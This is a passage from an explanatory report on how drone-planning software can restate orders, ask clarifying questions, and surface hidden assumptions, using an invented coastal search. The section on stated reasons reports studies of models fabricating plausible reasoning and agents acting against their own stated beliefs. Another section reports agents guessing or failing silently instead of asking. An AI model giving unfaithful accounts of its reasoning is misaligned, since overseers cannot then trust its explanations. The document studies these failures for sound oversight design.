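The restatement may be harder to link to the vehicles' data when several companies build the software. In one contest bid that includes OpenAI's model, Applied Intuition provides the interface and some digital commands, Sierra Nevada Corporation handles integration, and Noda AI supplies the orchestration software that controls the drones, according to a document described by the Los Angeles Times. If the interface generated the restatement by itself, the restatement could miss any change the orchestration software made later.

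Restating the final vehicle commands would cover every conversion, but the officer would learn little about the goal from a list of several hundred waypoints. A designer can instead restate the formal task and prove that the plan satisfies it. Bayat and colleagues do roughly this. A language model translates the request into a formula, and fixed rules turn the formula back into English, for example by writing "always" wherever the formula has that operator. The language model also offers an explanation, but the user's approval depends only on the sentence produced by the fixed rules.

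After approval, the software builds a controller, the program that steers the vehicle. It found a controller for 97% of the correctly translated requests that it could process, and every one of those controllers satisfied its formula. When a controller is proven to satisfy its formula, the officer needs to check only the formula, although the proof applies to a mathematical model of the vehicle, not the vehicle itself.

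Fixed rules cannot correct a wrong label. If the software had stored the wrong area under "blue", the sentence "always avoid the blue region" would still look right, so the user would also need to see the region on a map. The sentences can also become awkward when conditions are nested. Bayat and colleagues have not yet measured how human approval affects the outcome, so it isn't clear how many wrong formulas users would catch.

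### Translating the formal task back

Back-translation turns a formal task back into ordinary language. A language model can do this more fluently than fixed rules can, but if it is also given the original order, it may repeat that order instead of describing what the formal task contains.

In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of restatement with computer programs and mathematical statements. One model described a formal specification in English without seeing the original request. Another compared the description with the request and judged whether they meant the same thing. In one case, the request was to remove the first element of a list, but the specification removed the last one. The description mentioned the last element, so the comparison exposed the error.

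Amster and colleagues tested the judge on 3,234 cases in four formal languages. They scored it by averaging the share of correct specifications it accepted and the share of wrong ones it rejected. The score was 80% to 84% when a single model saw both the request and the specification, and 88% to 93% with the blind description. When the describing model could see the request, the share of wrong specifications that the judge detected fell by 6 to 9 percentage points.

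Much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. In one language, the blind method caught slightly more wrong specifications than a single model given the same guidance on what to look for. In the other three it caught fewer, and in the worst case detection fell from 96% to 88%. Fewer false alarms would help an officer who must read every warning before midnight, but a missed error could send drones over the village. In a version of the test where the judge also saw the specification, the advantage nearly disappeared with the strongest judge.

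Wang and colleagues tested back-translation on instructions for robots and other autonomous systems, measuring how often it ranked a wrong translation as more suspicious than a correct one. Guessing would score 0.5. Back-translation scored 0.63 on STL and 0.87 on SpaTiaL, a notation for spatial relations, but the two tests used different translation models, so the gap may not come from the notations. Asking a model to compare the instruction directly with the formula worked about as well, which fits the finding that a strong judge gains little from a blind description.

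Checking for consistency helped more. Wang and colleagues had the translator repeat each translation five times and counted how many versions agreed in meaning. When the versions in the STL test disagreed, the translation was wrong 78% of the time. But 38% of the consistent translations were wrong, because a model can make the same mistake every time. The inland Karsa could easily be such a mistake if the gazetteer always lists it first. Combining consistency with back-translation raised the scores to 0.71 and 0.92.

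The software can use the combined score to decide which translations to reject. Wang and colleagues set a threshold so that, on average, the system would accept a wrong translation for no more than 10% of all instructions. It then accepted 89% of the SpaTiaL instructions but only 35% of the STL ones. An officer using the weaker translator would have to rephrase or check about two orders in three.

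A fluent back-translation can also hide an error. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026) caution in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* that a successful round trip does not always mean the original translation was correct. Suppose the formal task keeps drones out of the village but omits the boats. A language model might summarise this as "stay clear of the village", and the comparison would show no error. Fixed rules would print "drones", so the officer could notice that the boats were missing.

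### Whether stated reasons match actions

Software built on a language model can also explain its plan, often by showing the reasoning text that the model wrote before deciding. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the action. Reasoning can seem sensible and still be unfaithful. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes how Anthropic researchers traced the internal computations of an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and found cases where it made up a plausible chain of reasoning to support an answer it had been given.

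In an agent, a program that acts as well as answers, the mismatch can occur between its reasoning and its stated decision, or between that decision and its action. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that language model agents carried out the decisions they stated but often drew the wrong conclusions from their own reasoning. For the coast search, this would be a reason to show the officer the final decision in a fixed field, such as "keep-out zone: 15 km inland", rather than a page of argument. The apparent rate of mismatch between stated and actual decisions varied about tenfold depending on whether the researchers guessed the stated decision from free text or had the model mark it explicitly.

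A machine may not act in line with what it states, even when the statement is clear. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a model moving through a simple grid that correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then chose it anyway. The paper gives only three such failures, as illustrations, so they don't show how common the problem is.

When a machine moves, its movement may also fail to match its stated reasoning. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) examined models that turn camera images and instructions into movement. Human evaluators of a leading driving model found that better reasoning did not consistently go with a better path. Reasoning can improve performance without explaining what the vehicle does. Additional training for faithfulness made a model 1.6 times as responsive to rare situations as a leading alternative, though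 the tests were synthetic.

There is also evidence that reasoning influences actions. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) describes experiments in which two small language models had to decide which files to move when some were locked. The researchers created pairs of histories that differed in whether a file was locked, then gave the model the reasoning it had written for the opposite case. The model's choice generally followed the swapped reasoning. But when the researchers changed only the sentences stating whether the file was locked, the choice changed in just one pair.

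If larger models behave the same way, an officer who corrects one sentence of a displayed explanation may not change the plan. When the officer reads "Karsa is 15 km inland" and types in the right location, the software needs to move the polygon in the formal task, plan the routes again and restate the new version.

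## Asking a question or restating the plan

The officer can type in the right location for Karsa only after reading the restatement closely enough to notice that the zone is inland. If the software had found both places in its gazetteer, it could have asked instead, "Do you mean Karsa on the shore or Karsa 15 km inland?" The question identifies the ambiguity, so the officer has to answer but doesn't have to look for an error. The advantage of a restatement is that the software can produce one without having detected any ambiguity.

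### Confident and wrong

Software is in doubt about an order when it gives a substantial probability to more than one reading. It can be in doubt and still prefer the right reading, or be confident and wrong, so there are four cases:

| | Preferred reading is right | Preferred reading is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software in doubt | A question takes up a little of the officer's time. A restatement does too. | A question leads the officer to the right reading. A restatement works if the officer notices the error. |
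| Software confident | It asks nothing. A restatement gives the officer something to read and approve. | It asks nothing. Only a restatement can expose the error. |

The rule about fast boats belongs in the bottom right. If the software can interpret "fast" only as current speed, it has no second reading to ask about. Language models also make errors of this kind. For example, the translator that Wang and colleagues tested repeated some wrong translations every time.

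A designer could have the software ask a fixed list of questions about every order, even when it detects no ambiguity. Asking "By what hour?" would expose a misheard deadline. But the officer would have to answer the whole list each time. The designer would also have to foresee each misreading, and few would think to include "What do you mean by fast?"

Software that notices an ambiguity can also pick one reading, state it and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a test of research agents with incomplete queries, sorts responses into three groups: the agent asks, states an assumption and proceeds, or shows no sign of having noticed the ambiguity. A stated assumption resembles a restatement, but like a question, it requires the software to notice an ambiguity first. A full restatement covers every goal and limit in the formal task, including those the software did not flag as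 ambiguous.

As an invented example, suppose software misreads 20 of 100 orders and has low confidence in 12 of those 20 readings. Questions would catch at most those 12. If the officer catches 60% of misreadings from a restatement, as in the earlier example, restating every order would also catch 12. Using both would catch up to about 17, because the restatement would expose 60% of the eight high-confidence misreadings. This assumes that answering questions doesn't make the officer read the restatement less carefully.

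### What a question is worth

Decision theorists of the 1960s developed a rule for when to pay for information, and it applies to software deciding whether to interrupt someone. The software should ask when the expected loss that an answer would avoid is larger than the cost of asking:

> value of a question = expected loss from acting now − expected loss from acting on the answer

Suppose the software assigns a 60% probability that radio silence covers the 0600 report, in which case a boat must carry the report back, and a 40% probability that the fleet may transmit it. The designers have set the loss from breaking silence wrongly at 100 points, because the raiders might hear the signal, and the loss from staying silent unnecessarily at 30, because the report would arrive late.

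| Choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Transmit the report | 0.6 × 100 = 60 |
| Stay silent and carry it back | 0.4 × 30 = 12 |
| Ask, then follow a correct answer | 0 |

Without an answer, the software's best choice is to stay silent, with an expected loss of 12 points. A correct answer would avoid that loss, so the question is worth 12 points. If interrupting the officer on the quay loses 2 points, the software should ask. Once the boats are at sea, asking would break silence and might lose 100, so it should not ask. If a hurried officer answers wrongly one time in ten, the expected loss after asking is 7.2 points (0.6 × 0.1 × 100 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 30), and the value of the question falls from 12 to 4.8.

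Sometimes software should not ask even when it is completely unsure. If it gives each Karsa a 50% probability, it can keep the drones away from both. This causes a loss only if the officer meant the hamlet, because the search then skips the village unnecessarily. If the designers put that loss at 3 points, asking would prevent an average loss of 1.5 points, which is less than the 2 points deducted for asking.

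But the software supplies the probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose it assigns a 99% probability that ranking boats by current speed is correct, and a wrong ranking would lose 100 points. It then calculates that the question is worth 1 point and doesn't ask. The officer, who knows the ranking is wrong, would have valued the question at 100 points.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that uses a language model to estimate the value of asking a question and the value of acting at once. The model lists several things the user might want and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answer to a possible question, updates the weights and scores the best action that would follow. The assistant asks only if this score is higher than the score for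 acting at once.

They tested it in a simulated household, described in text, with over 230 objects. The assistant had to prepare meals for a user with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk, and had to ask all its questions before starting to cook. It satisfied about half the preferences, almost the same share as an assistant that always asked, but it asked only one eleventh as many questions. When it also had examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% to 59%, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions. More than 40% of the preferences still went unmet. The assistant that always asked did no better, so asking too few questions probably wasn't the main problem.

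### KnowNo and conformal prediction

The value of a question depends on how probable each reading of the order is, and a language model's confidence in each reading may be badly wrong. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past cases to set a threshold for those confidence scores. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used it in their KnowNo system to decide when a robot should ask a person.

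Applied to orders, the method has five steps:

1. Engineers collect past orders and label the right reading of each.
2. They record the score, between 0 and 1, that the language model gave to each right reading.
3. They choose a target, such as 90%, and set a threshold that about 90% of those scores reach.
4. For a new order, the model proposes four readings and scores them, along with a fifth option for "not listed here". The software keeps every option that reaches the threshold.
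5. If one option remains, the software acts on it. If several remain, it asks the person to choose.

With N past orders and an allowed error rate ε, the threshold is the k-th highest of the recorded scores, where k is (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. For 99 past orders and a 90% target, k is 90, so the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. Suppose that score is 0.25. If the new order comes from the same source as the old ones, the score of its right reading is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100. It has a 10% chance of landing in the bottom ten, where it would miss the threshold. This gives the coverage guarantee:

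> probability that the right reading is among the options kept ≥ 1 − ε

In the coast order, the model might score the hamlet at 0.60 and the village at 0.35. Both scores reach 0.25, so the software would ask which Karsa the officer means. If the scores were 0.93 and 0.04, only the hamlet would reach 0.25, and the software would draw the zone inland without asking.

The guarantee allows for such errors because it applies to all orders taken together, not to each kind. If one order in ten names a place that appears twice in the gazetteer, the software could misread all of those and still reach 90%.

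Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo with simulated and real robots. In one experiment, a robot arm had to sort three toy food items according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which were available to the language model. The robot completed 74% of 50 trials, against a target success rate of 75%, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. But it asked in 92% of the trials. A simpler method, which kept adding options until their combined scores passed a set level, asked in every trial.

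The guarantee holds even if the language model scores the options poorly, but the person then has to answer more questions. GPT-3.5 tended to favour the last two options on the list. With a target success rate of 85%, it still planned correctly 87% of the time, but it needed help in 86% of cases. A version of Google's PaLM 2 reached almost the same success rate with help in 67% of cases.

The guarantee doesn't hold if new orders differ from those used for calibration. Suppose engineers calibrate the software during exercises on a coast where every place name is unique, and a unit then uses it on a coast where two villages share a name. Nobody can say how often the correct reading's score will reach the threshold there. Ren and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing their calibration cases at random from the range of scenarios they had defined for each experiment. But a unit can't sample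 the orders it will receive next month. It could recalibrate after collecting enough orders on the new coast, since labelling 400 cases took between an hour and a half and four hours, but until then it would have no guarantee.

KnowNo also relies on the person answering correctly and on the text given to the language model including every relevant object. If the gazetteer listed only the inland Karsa, the village could not appear among the options. The software would then ask only if "not listed here" scored high enough.

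### Choosing and wording the question

Some questions are also more useful than others. In 2013, Deits and colleagues had a robot choose the question that would most reduce its uncertainty about what a command referred to. The robot asked it straight after the command, without weighing whether the answer was worth the interruption. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used ambiguous factual questions to compare their assistant with two uncertainty-based methods. With GPT-5.4-mini, those methods were about as accurate as the assistant but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions. Some of the extra questions probably settled details that made no difference to the answer. Similarly, asking the officer which Karsa to avoid would be of little use if the drones could avoid both.

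The person also has to understand the question. In *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics*, Tellex, Knepper and colleagues studied robots that assembled IKEA tables and asked a person for help when something went wrong. Their software modelled how a listener would interpret each possible request and chose the one the listener was most likely to understand. For example, if there were several white legs in the room, a robot would ask for "the white leg that is on the black table".

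The review draft of *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* reports an online test in which people read a request and chose one of five videos showing what they would do:

| Request | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| "Help me" | 21% |
| Standard phrase with a part number | 47% |
| Chosen to fit the scene, without modelling the listener | 52% |
| Chosen by modelling the listener | 64% |
| Written by the researchers | 94% |

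In a second experiment, 16 people worked on their own assembly task and helped the robots when asked. Those who heard the specific requests helped without error 78% of the time, compared with 57% for those who heard only "Please help me". They also seemed to respond faster, but with so few people this difference could have been due to chance. Some participants replied with questions, which the robots could not handle.

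These robots asked because a sensor had detected a failure, such as a dropped table leg, so the experiment doesn't show whether a robot would notice an ambiguous order. It does suggest that "Please clarify Karsa" would be a poor question for an officer who knows only one Karsa. A better question would mention both places and give each one's distance from the sea.

### How often language models ask

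Software that takes orders in plain language will probably rely on a language model to notice ambiguities. Several benchmarks from 2026 remove information from a task and record whether the model asks for it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models a tool for questioning the user and workplace tasks with information missing, and ran 100 sessions with each model. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave incomplete instructions to agents that set up and maintain computer systems.

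| Source | Model | Sessions or runs in which it asked |
|---|---|---|
| *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* | GPT-5.2 | 52% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 0% |
| *Coding Agents Are Guessing* | Haiku | 38% or 45%, depending on the surrounding software |
| | DeepSeek-v4 | 1.7% |

When the models did ask, they often asked late. GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through its actions on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 halfway through. On the coast, the boats would then be asking in the middle of the night, when a question would break radio silence. A designer could avoid this by making the software ask all its questions before launch, as Nguyen-Hien and colleagues did in the household.

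An agent that doesn't ask may guess or simply stop. DeepSeek-v4 went ahead in 83% of its runs and neither acted nor asked in about 15%. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* calls this second outcome a silent failure. An officer might prefer it to a wrong guess, but not if nobody noticed until 0600 that the boats had never left the quay.

The program around the model also affects how often it asks. In the same study, a small OpenAI coding model asked three times as often in OpenAI's own program as in another one. The researchers suspect that OpenAI's program made asking an explicit option. But *AM-Bench* (2026), which uses 48 tasks with ambiguous or missing information, found that the same change to the surrounding program could make one model more successful and another less so. A vendor who replaces the language model in an orchestrator would therefore have to test again whether it asks.

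It is easy to make a model ask more often, but that doesn't solve the problem. In Li, Wu and Meng's experiments in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), models that were only told to clarify either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that raising GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort above the low setting didn't help either. The model then asked very few questions, apparently because it used the extra reasoning to improve its answer.

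Some benchmarks therefore measure more than how often a model asks. *LHAW* (2026), which supplied the tasks for *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measures how much performance improves per question. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to ask when the answer is worth having. It asked questions about 86% of vague instructions. Across vague and clear instructions together, it decided correctly whether to ask 84% of the time, the best result among the methods compared. Other methods that asked about equally often differed widely in how well they chose when to ask.

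None of these tests involved vehicles or military orders, and newer models may behave differently. Most such benchmarks also rely on a simulated user, who may be easier to question than a real one. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) makes the simulation more realistic by including miscommunication and users who change what they want without saying so.

### How people check after answering questions

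Searches in early December 2026 found no experiment that compared questions with restatements on the same orders. The nearest evidence comes from a version of the test with ambiguous factual questions, where Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the simulated user correct a wrong answer. A correctable answer works somewhat like a restatement because it gives the user one reading to accept or reject. With this option, their assistant asked fewer questions and needed less clarification overall, even counting the corrections. That favours showing a reading over asking about it, but the simulated user had a precise goal and instructions to correct any answer that missed it. The researchers also report that their method held up with an inattentive simulated user, but they have not yet tested it with real people.

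In an experiment reported in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), people checked an assistant's recommendations less carefully after answering its questions. The 180 participants made everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging for someone to install it. Each task had three parts, each with a firm requirement, such as installation within a week. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about preferences and followed the answers. Everyone received one correct recommendation and two that each broke a requirement.

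| | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Part of the rise in acceptance was reasonable. The assistant that asked had followed people's preferences, whereas the other had chosen between the options at random, which gave the second assistant's users more reason to request changes. When Zheng and colleagues looked only at the faulty paragraphs, the difference in acceptance between the two groups was small enough to be due to chance, as was the difference in how often people described the error in their requests.

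The location of the error made a clearer difference. Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted a recommendation when the error was in a part the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when the error was in the part the assistant had not asked about. They also described the error less often when the assistant had asked about that part (23% of cases, compared with 37%). Answering a question about installation seems to have led people to assume the assistant had handled installation correctly, even when it proposed two weeks instead of one.

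An officer who has just told the software which Karsa to avoid may make the same assumption. The software could move the zone to the right village and still apply a margin of 50 metres, and the officer might approve it because the question about Karsa seemed settled. After the officer answers, the software should therefore restate everything it has stored about the zone, including its width and the vehicles it applies to.

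Questions can still help. In the invented example of 20 misreadings, questions and restatements together caught about 17. Participants' rejection of faulty recommendations fell from 61% to 48%. If the officer's chance of catching a confident error fell in the same proportion, the two methods together would still catch about 16, compared with 12 for either alone. But shopping decisions may be a poor guide to how an officer behaves, and an officer who approves dozens of restatements a night may come to approve them out of habit.

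## Assumptions the machine does not know it is making

An officer who doubts that questions and restatements will expose every misreading might add a sixth sentence to the coast order: "State your assumptions." The software could answer:

> Drones fly at 120 metres. The keep-out margin is 50 metres. Fog before dawn is 70% likely.

The officer can check and correct each line of the answer. But suppose the designers gave the planner only two types of small boat, fishing and hostile, and tonight a boat carrying refugees is heading for the beach. The planner has no category for that boat, and the officer can't learn this from the answer.

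### Settings, estimates and built-in conditions

The planner relies on three kinds of assumption, and its answer covers only two of them.

| Kind | Coast example | What the software has stored | Does the answer include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Drones fly at 120 metres | A value | Yes |
| Estimate | Fog before dawn is 70% likely | A probability | Yes |
| Built-in condition | Every small boat is either fishing or hostile | Nothing beyond the two types | No |

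To answer the officer, the software prints its stored values and probabilities. None of them represents the assumption that there are only two types of small boat. The planner has no way to represent a third type, so it can't give a probability that one exists.

Asking how sure the software is doesn't help either. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the planner expects 90% of small boats to be fishing and 10% to be hostile. It also expects one fishing boat in 1,000 to run for the beach at night without lights, and one hostile boat in 20. When the refugees' boat does this, the planner calculates:

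> probability of hostile = (0.10 × 0.05) ÷ (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.001) = 85%

Hostile boats and fishing boats both rarely run in without lights, but the two probabilities still have to add up to 100%. If the designers had included refugees as 5% of small boats, reduced fishing boats to 85%, and expected half the refugees' boats to run in without lights, the same sighting would have given a 16% probability of hostile and 81% of refugees. Engineers can calibrate the software's probabilities against past cases, but that won't correct the original 85% probability of hostile if those cases contained no refugees.

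A language model may mention refugees when it explains the order, because its training text includes them. But if the planner behind it still has only two types, the planner will still give the boat an 85% probability of being hostile. The explanation can't affect that estimate until someone adds refugees to the planner as a third type.

### Where built-in conditions come from

Many planning programs treat anything they have no record of as false, a practice called closed-world modelling. Travellers do the same when they see no Sunday train on a timetable and conclude that none runs. The rule lets a planner answer every question with a yes or a no, but it also makes the planner treat a true statement as false if it is missing from the data. Once the faulty maintenance record had removed the two boats' transponders from the list, the software had nothing to switch off, so it counted the boats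 as silent.

Designers may also leave out a variable. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a self-driving car trained in a simulator that has no ambulances. When a real ambulance approaches, the car keeps driving because its model does not distinguish a road with an ambulance from one without, and more practice in the same simulator would not change that.

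Training data can mislead a planner even when they are accurate. Suppose the planner learned from ten years of records which beaches raiders use. The north beach had few landings because the navy patrolled it every night. Nobody is patrolling it tonight, but the planner still ranks it as safe and sends the drones elsewhere. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) examines this problem in child welfare. If social workers stepped in after a report and the child did well, a model trained on that outcome may rate similar children as low-risk even when nobody steps in.

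Other conditions come from unwritten conventions. *TestJack* (2026), which audits tests for coding software, points out that task writers routinely omit requirements they expect any reader to infer. A designer from a coast where fishing crews always show lights might treat an unlit boat as suspicious without thinking of the lights as a local custom.

Designers could document many of these conditions but never all of them, because nobody can list every precondition for an action to succeed. AI researchers call this the qualification problem. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, used the example of crossing a river in a rowing boat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and fit each other, yet anyone can still think of further requirements. For the boats on the quay, the tide must cover the sandbar at the river mouth and the propellers must be free of nets. A planner must assume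 that most such conditions hold unless it has information to the contrary, and it can use only information it can represent.

### What language models list

Language models can list many of the choices they make. In *AssumptionMiner*, Wu (2026) had models write code and then identify assumptions in it. Wu counted something as an assumption if the request didn't state it, the code behaved as if it were true, and another choice would also have satisfied the request but changed how the program behaved. For example, a model that writes a login system may choose an outdated way of storing passwords.

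The benchmark has 180 tasks with 676 annotated assumptions, nearly four per task. A combination of open-source models scored 0.82 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses assumptions or reports false ones. When Wu also required each item to name the same design decision as the reference list, the best open-source score was 0.66.

A list of this kind could help the officer, because it might include choices such as "ranks boats by current speed". A language model that read the planner's code might also notice that the planner has only two types of boat. The model would have much less evidence if the condition came from the data, as with the patrols on the north beach.

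Zhang and Coston tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on conditions that come from data. Each model received a description of a prediction problem, a data dictionary and ten example rows, and had to write code and explain its approach. The goal was to predict what would happen without an intervention. One correct method uses only past cases in which nobody intervened:

> expected outcome without intervention = expected recorded outcome among similar cases without intervention

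On the coast, this would mean learning only from nights without patrols. The table shows the share of answers whose code handled the problem correctly when the prompt contained no hint.

| Setting | Six models tested in August 2026 | Five newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0% | 23% |
| Healthcare | 0% | 2% |
| Employment | 20% | 78% |

The newer models often mentioned the problem in their explanation but did not fix it in the code. This happened in 57% of child-welfare answers and 40% of healthcare answers. Anyone who ran the code without noticing the warning in the explanation would have got predictions for the wrong situation.

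The correct method also assumes that, among nights that look alike in the records, the navy didn't choose which ones to patrol for reasons linked to the risk. If it sent patrols in response to unrecorded tip-offs, the nights without patrols were the safer ones, and the estimate of risk will be too low. Nobody could detect this error from the records alone.

### Robots that test their designers' assumptions

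Designers can also list what each of a robot's algorithms assumes and write a small program, called a checker, to test each assumption while the robot works. *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits* (Gautam, Whiting and colleagues, 2022) introduced this approach as assumption-alignment tracking.

Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, tried it on two simulated robots and a real robot arm. One simulated robot had to find its charger with the help of an overhead camera. Its mapping program assumed, among other things, that the robot was blue, the charger was red and nothing else had either colour. The researchers also wrote progress checkers, which measure things such as average speed and can reveal trouble whatever its cause. The robot used both kinds of reading to predict when it would finish:

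> predicted total time = time so far + planned time remaining × correction factor

The planned time is right only if all the assumptions hold. The correction factor comes from past runs with similar readings. Across four mazes, runs with more violations of these assumptions per unit of time took longer, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89.

When Cao and colleagues introduced a familiar problem, camera noise, partway through a run, the prediction based on assumption checkers immediately became more pessimistic. When they damaged a wheel more severely than in any training run, the checkers detected the violation, but the robot still predicted that it would arrive in time.

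In a test with the robot arm, a person moved each block just as the arm reached for it. The checker for moving objects malfunctioned, and the prediction based only on assumption checkers indicated likely success throughout the minute that the person kept doing this. The progress checkers indicated failure after 30 to 40 seconds. They would be less useful with the refugees' boat, because a search can proceed at normal speed even if it puts a boat in the wrong category.

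Tracking also takes a lot of work to build. For the charger task, it took more than 2,700 lines of code, compared with about 1,100 for the algorithms that steered the robot. Designers may be able to save some of this work, because a subset of checkers covering only the sensors still distinguished well between success and failure. However, Cao and colleagues acknowledge that identifying every assumption may be infeasible. They also left some known assumptions without a checker, such as the one about the camera's position.

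A second assessment can judge whether to trust the robot's prediction. *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023) bases this judgment partly on how far the current readings are from those in the training runs. This addresses cases like the damaged wheel, where the robot had no comparable experience, but it still requires a checker that reacts to the problem.

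Israelsen and Ahmed (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, warn that the number of assumptions behind a sophisticated agent can be "staggeringly large". To complement tracking them, they have the agent assess its own model of the decision. The robot in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), for example, simulates its task 100 times and reports the result as a phrase such as "good confidence". The coast software could do the same, but its 100 simulated nights would contain only fishing boats and raiders, so operators would get no warning about refugees from the phrase it reported.

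### Learning blind spots from an expert

An expert who watches the machine work may reveal a condition that its designers missed. Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested this with two simple video games, using a simulated expert in place of a person. In one, based on Flappy Bird, an agent learned to steer a bird through gaps between pipes. The researchers then changed some pipes to copper and made it dangerous to fly high near them. The agent could not perceive what the pipes were made of.

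By the paper's definition, an agent has a blind spot when its action would be unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that look the same to it. One bad result is therefore enough to identify a blind spot, but no number of good results can rule one out. The agent learned from an expert's feedback where its blind spots probably were, then asked for help in those situations.

The expert either demonstrated the right way to fly or corrected the agent as it flew. These are the results with an expert who objected only to costly mistakes:

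| Agent | Score | How often it asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | −316 | 0% |
| Learned from demonstrations, after which the expert reviewed its differing actions | −373 | 5% |
| Learned from demonstrations only | −186 | 23% |
| Learned from corrections | −125 | 14% |
| Always asks | 13 | 100% |

Corrections worked better because they covered the situations that the agent's own actions led to. The expert flew low near copper pipes, so the demonstrations never showed the danger of flying high. In the version with a review, the agent learned that its initial choices were acceptable, stopped asking and then flew too high. Similarly, an experienced coastal crew might steer well clear of the refugees' boat, so a recording of the trip would not show how to classify it. The software would learn more from an instructor who interrupted it as it labelled the boat hostile.

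The method works only if the agent's blind spots correlate with something it can already perceive. A car might learn to ask for help near large vehicles of a certain colour, even though it has no concept of an ambulance. If refugees and raiders use the same boats at the same speeds, the software could only learn to ask about every such boat. Under radio silence it could not ask, so the officer would have to decide in advance what the drones should do.

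### Outside reviewers

People who did not build the system can write a checklist of what to tell it. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) sets out 40 practices to help software developers make their expectations explicit for coding agents. A colleague told to make a database query "fast" will probably ask how fast, but an agent may make its own assumption. One team interviewed for the framework writes "must" instead of "should" because an agent may treat "should" as optional.

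One extra sentence in a prompt can make a large difference. When Zhang and Coston described the intervention and how people would use the predictions, nearly all of the newer models' code correctly handled the effect of past decisions. When the prompt spelled out the target, the necessary assumption and the procedure, 99% to 100% of answers handled it correctly. The models could apply the method, but someone had to know that the problem called for it.

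The coast planner's designers could list every type of boat and every variable the planner uses, and show the list to people who know the coast. A coastguard officer who read "small boats: fishing, hostile" would probably ask about refugees. Spotting a gap in a short list is easier than thinking of every possible precondition.

The reviewers should write down their own types of boat before they see the software's, because experts can easily adopt a machine's way of framing a problem. Zhang and Coston cite a randomised study in which language model agents were randomly assigned preferences about how to set up an analysis. Expert analysts followed those preferences in 86% of their choices.

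A second model can also look for missing premises. In *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals* (2025), a language model reviews plans from a conventional planner. One plan for fetching a beer was valid by the planner's rules but left the fridge open. The language model pointed out the missing step of closing it, because it had information about fridges that the planner lacked.

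Where the search starts also matters. *HiddenLens* (2026) first identifies ambiguous terms in a software requirement, then uses a language model to state the assumption hidden in each one, the risk of failure and a question that would settle it. This method might well expose the problem with "fast" in the coast order, but it would be less likely to find the missing refugees, because no ambiguous word in the order points to them.

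A second model may also be a poor reviewer. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested coding agents on chains of 20 requests, each building on the last. The agents completed most requests individually but only about half of the chains. When asked to review work, they could barely tell correct work from incorrect work. A single outside message that the work was wrong recovered part of the loss, but a fresh start without that message did not. An officer's correction may therefore help more than another round of review by the software.

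### Monitors during the search

Once someone has identified a condition, a monitor can test whether it holds during the operation. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) describes a simulated service robot that checked its designers' assumptions about its surroundings as it moved. With the monitor, the robot stayed safe in more of the environment than those assumptions covered.

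Software can derive some of these conditions. The method in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) first checks that a vehicle would be safe if its vision system made no errors. It then works out the weakest condition on the vision system's output that still keeps the vehicle safe, and a monitor checks the output against that condition. A designer does not have to think of the condition, but someone must already have written down the safety requirement.

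*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists what designers should specify for each monitor. For the transponders, it might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The boats transmit nothing |
| Signal | A receiver on each boat, read every second |
| Threshold | Any transmission on the transponder frequency |
| Response and deadline | At the quay, hold the boat. At sea, cut power to the mast within five seconds |
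| Authority | The officer at the quay, the software at sea |

This would catch the error that no display based on the maintenance record could show, because the receiver doesn't use the record. But monitors can also fail, for example if a threshold is wrong or they send so many alerts that people stop reading them.

A monitor for the assumption that there are only two types of boat is harder to build, because no sensor can detect that a boat is neither type. The software could compare its observations with its model's predictions. In the invented example, the planner's model predicts that only about six small boats in 1,000 will run for the beach without lights. One such boat is weak evidence against the model, since raiders are rare too. If ten of the first fifty boats do it, the model is probably missing something.

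### What the officer can guess about the lieutenant

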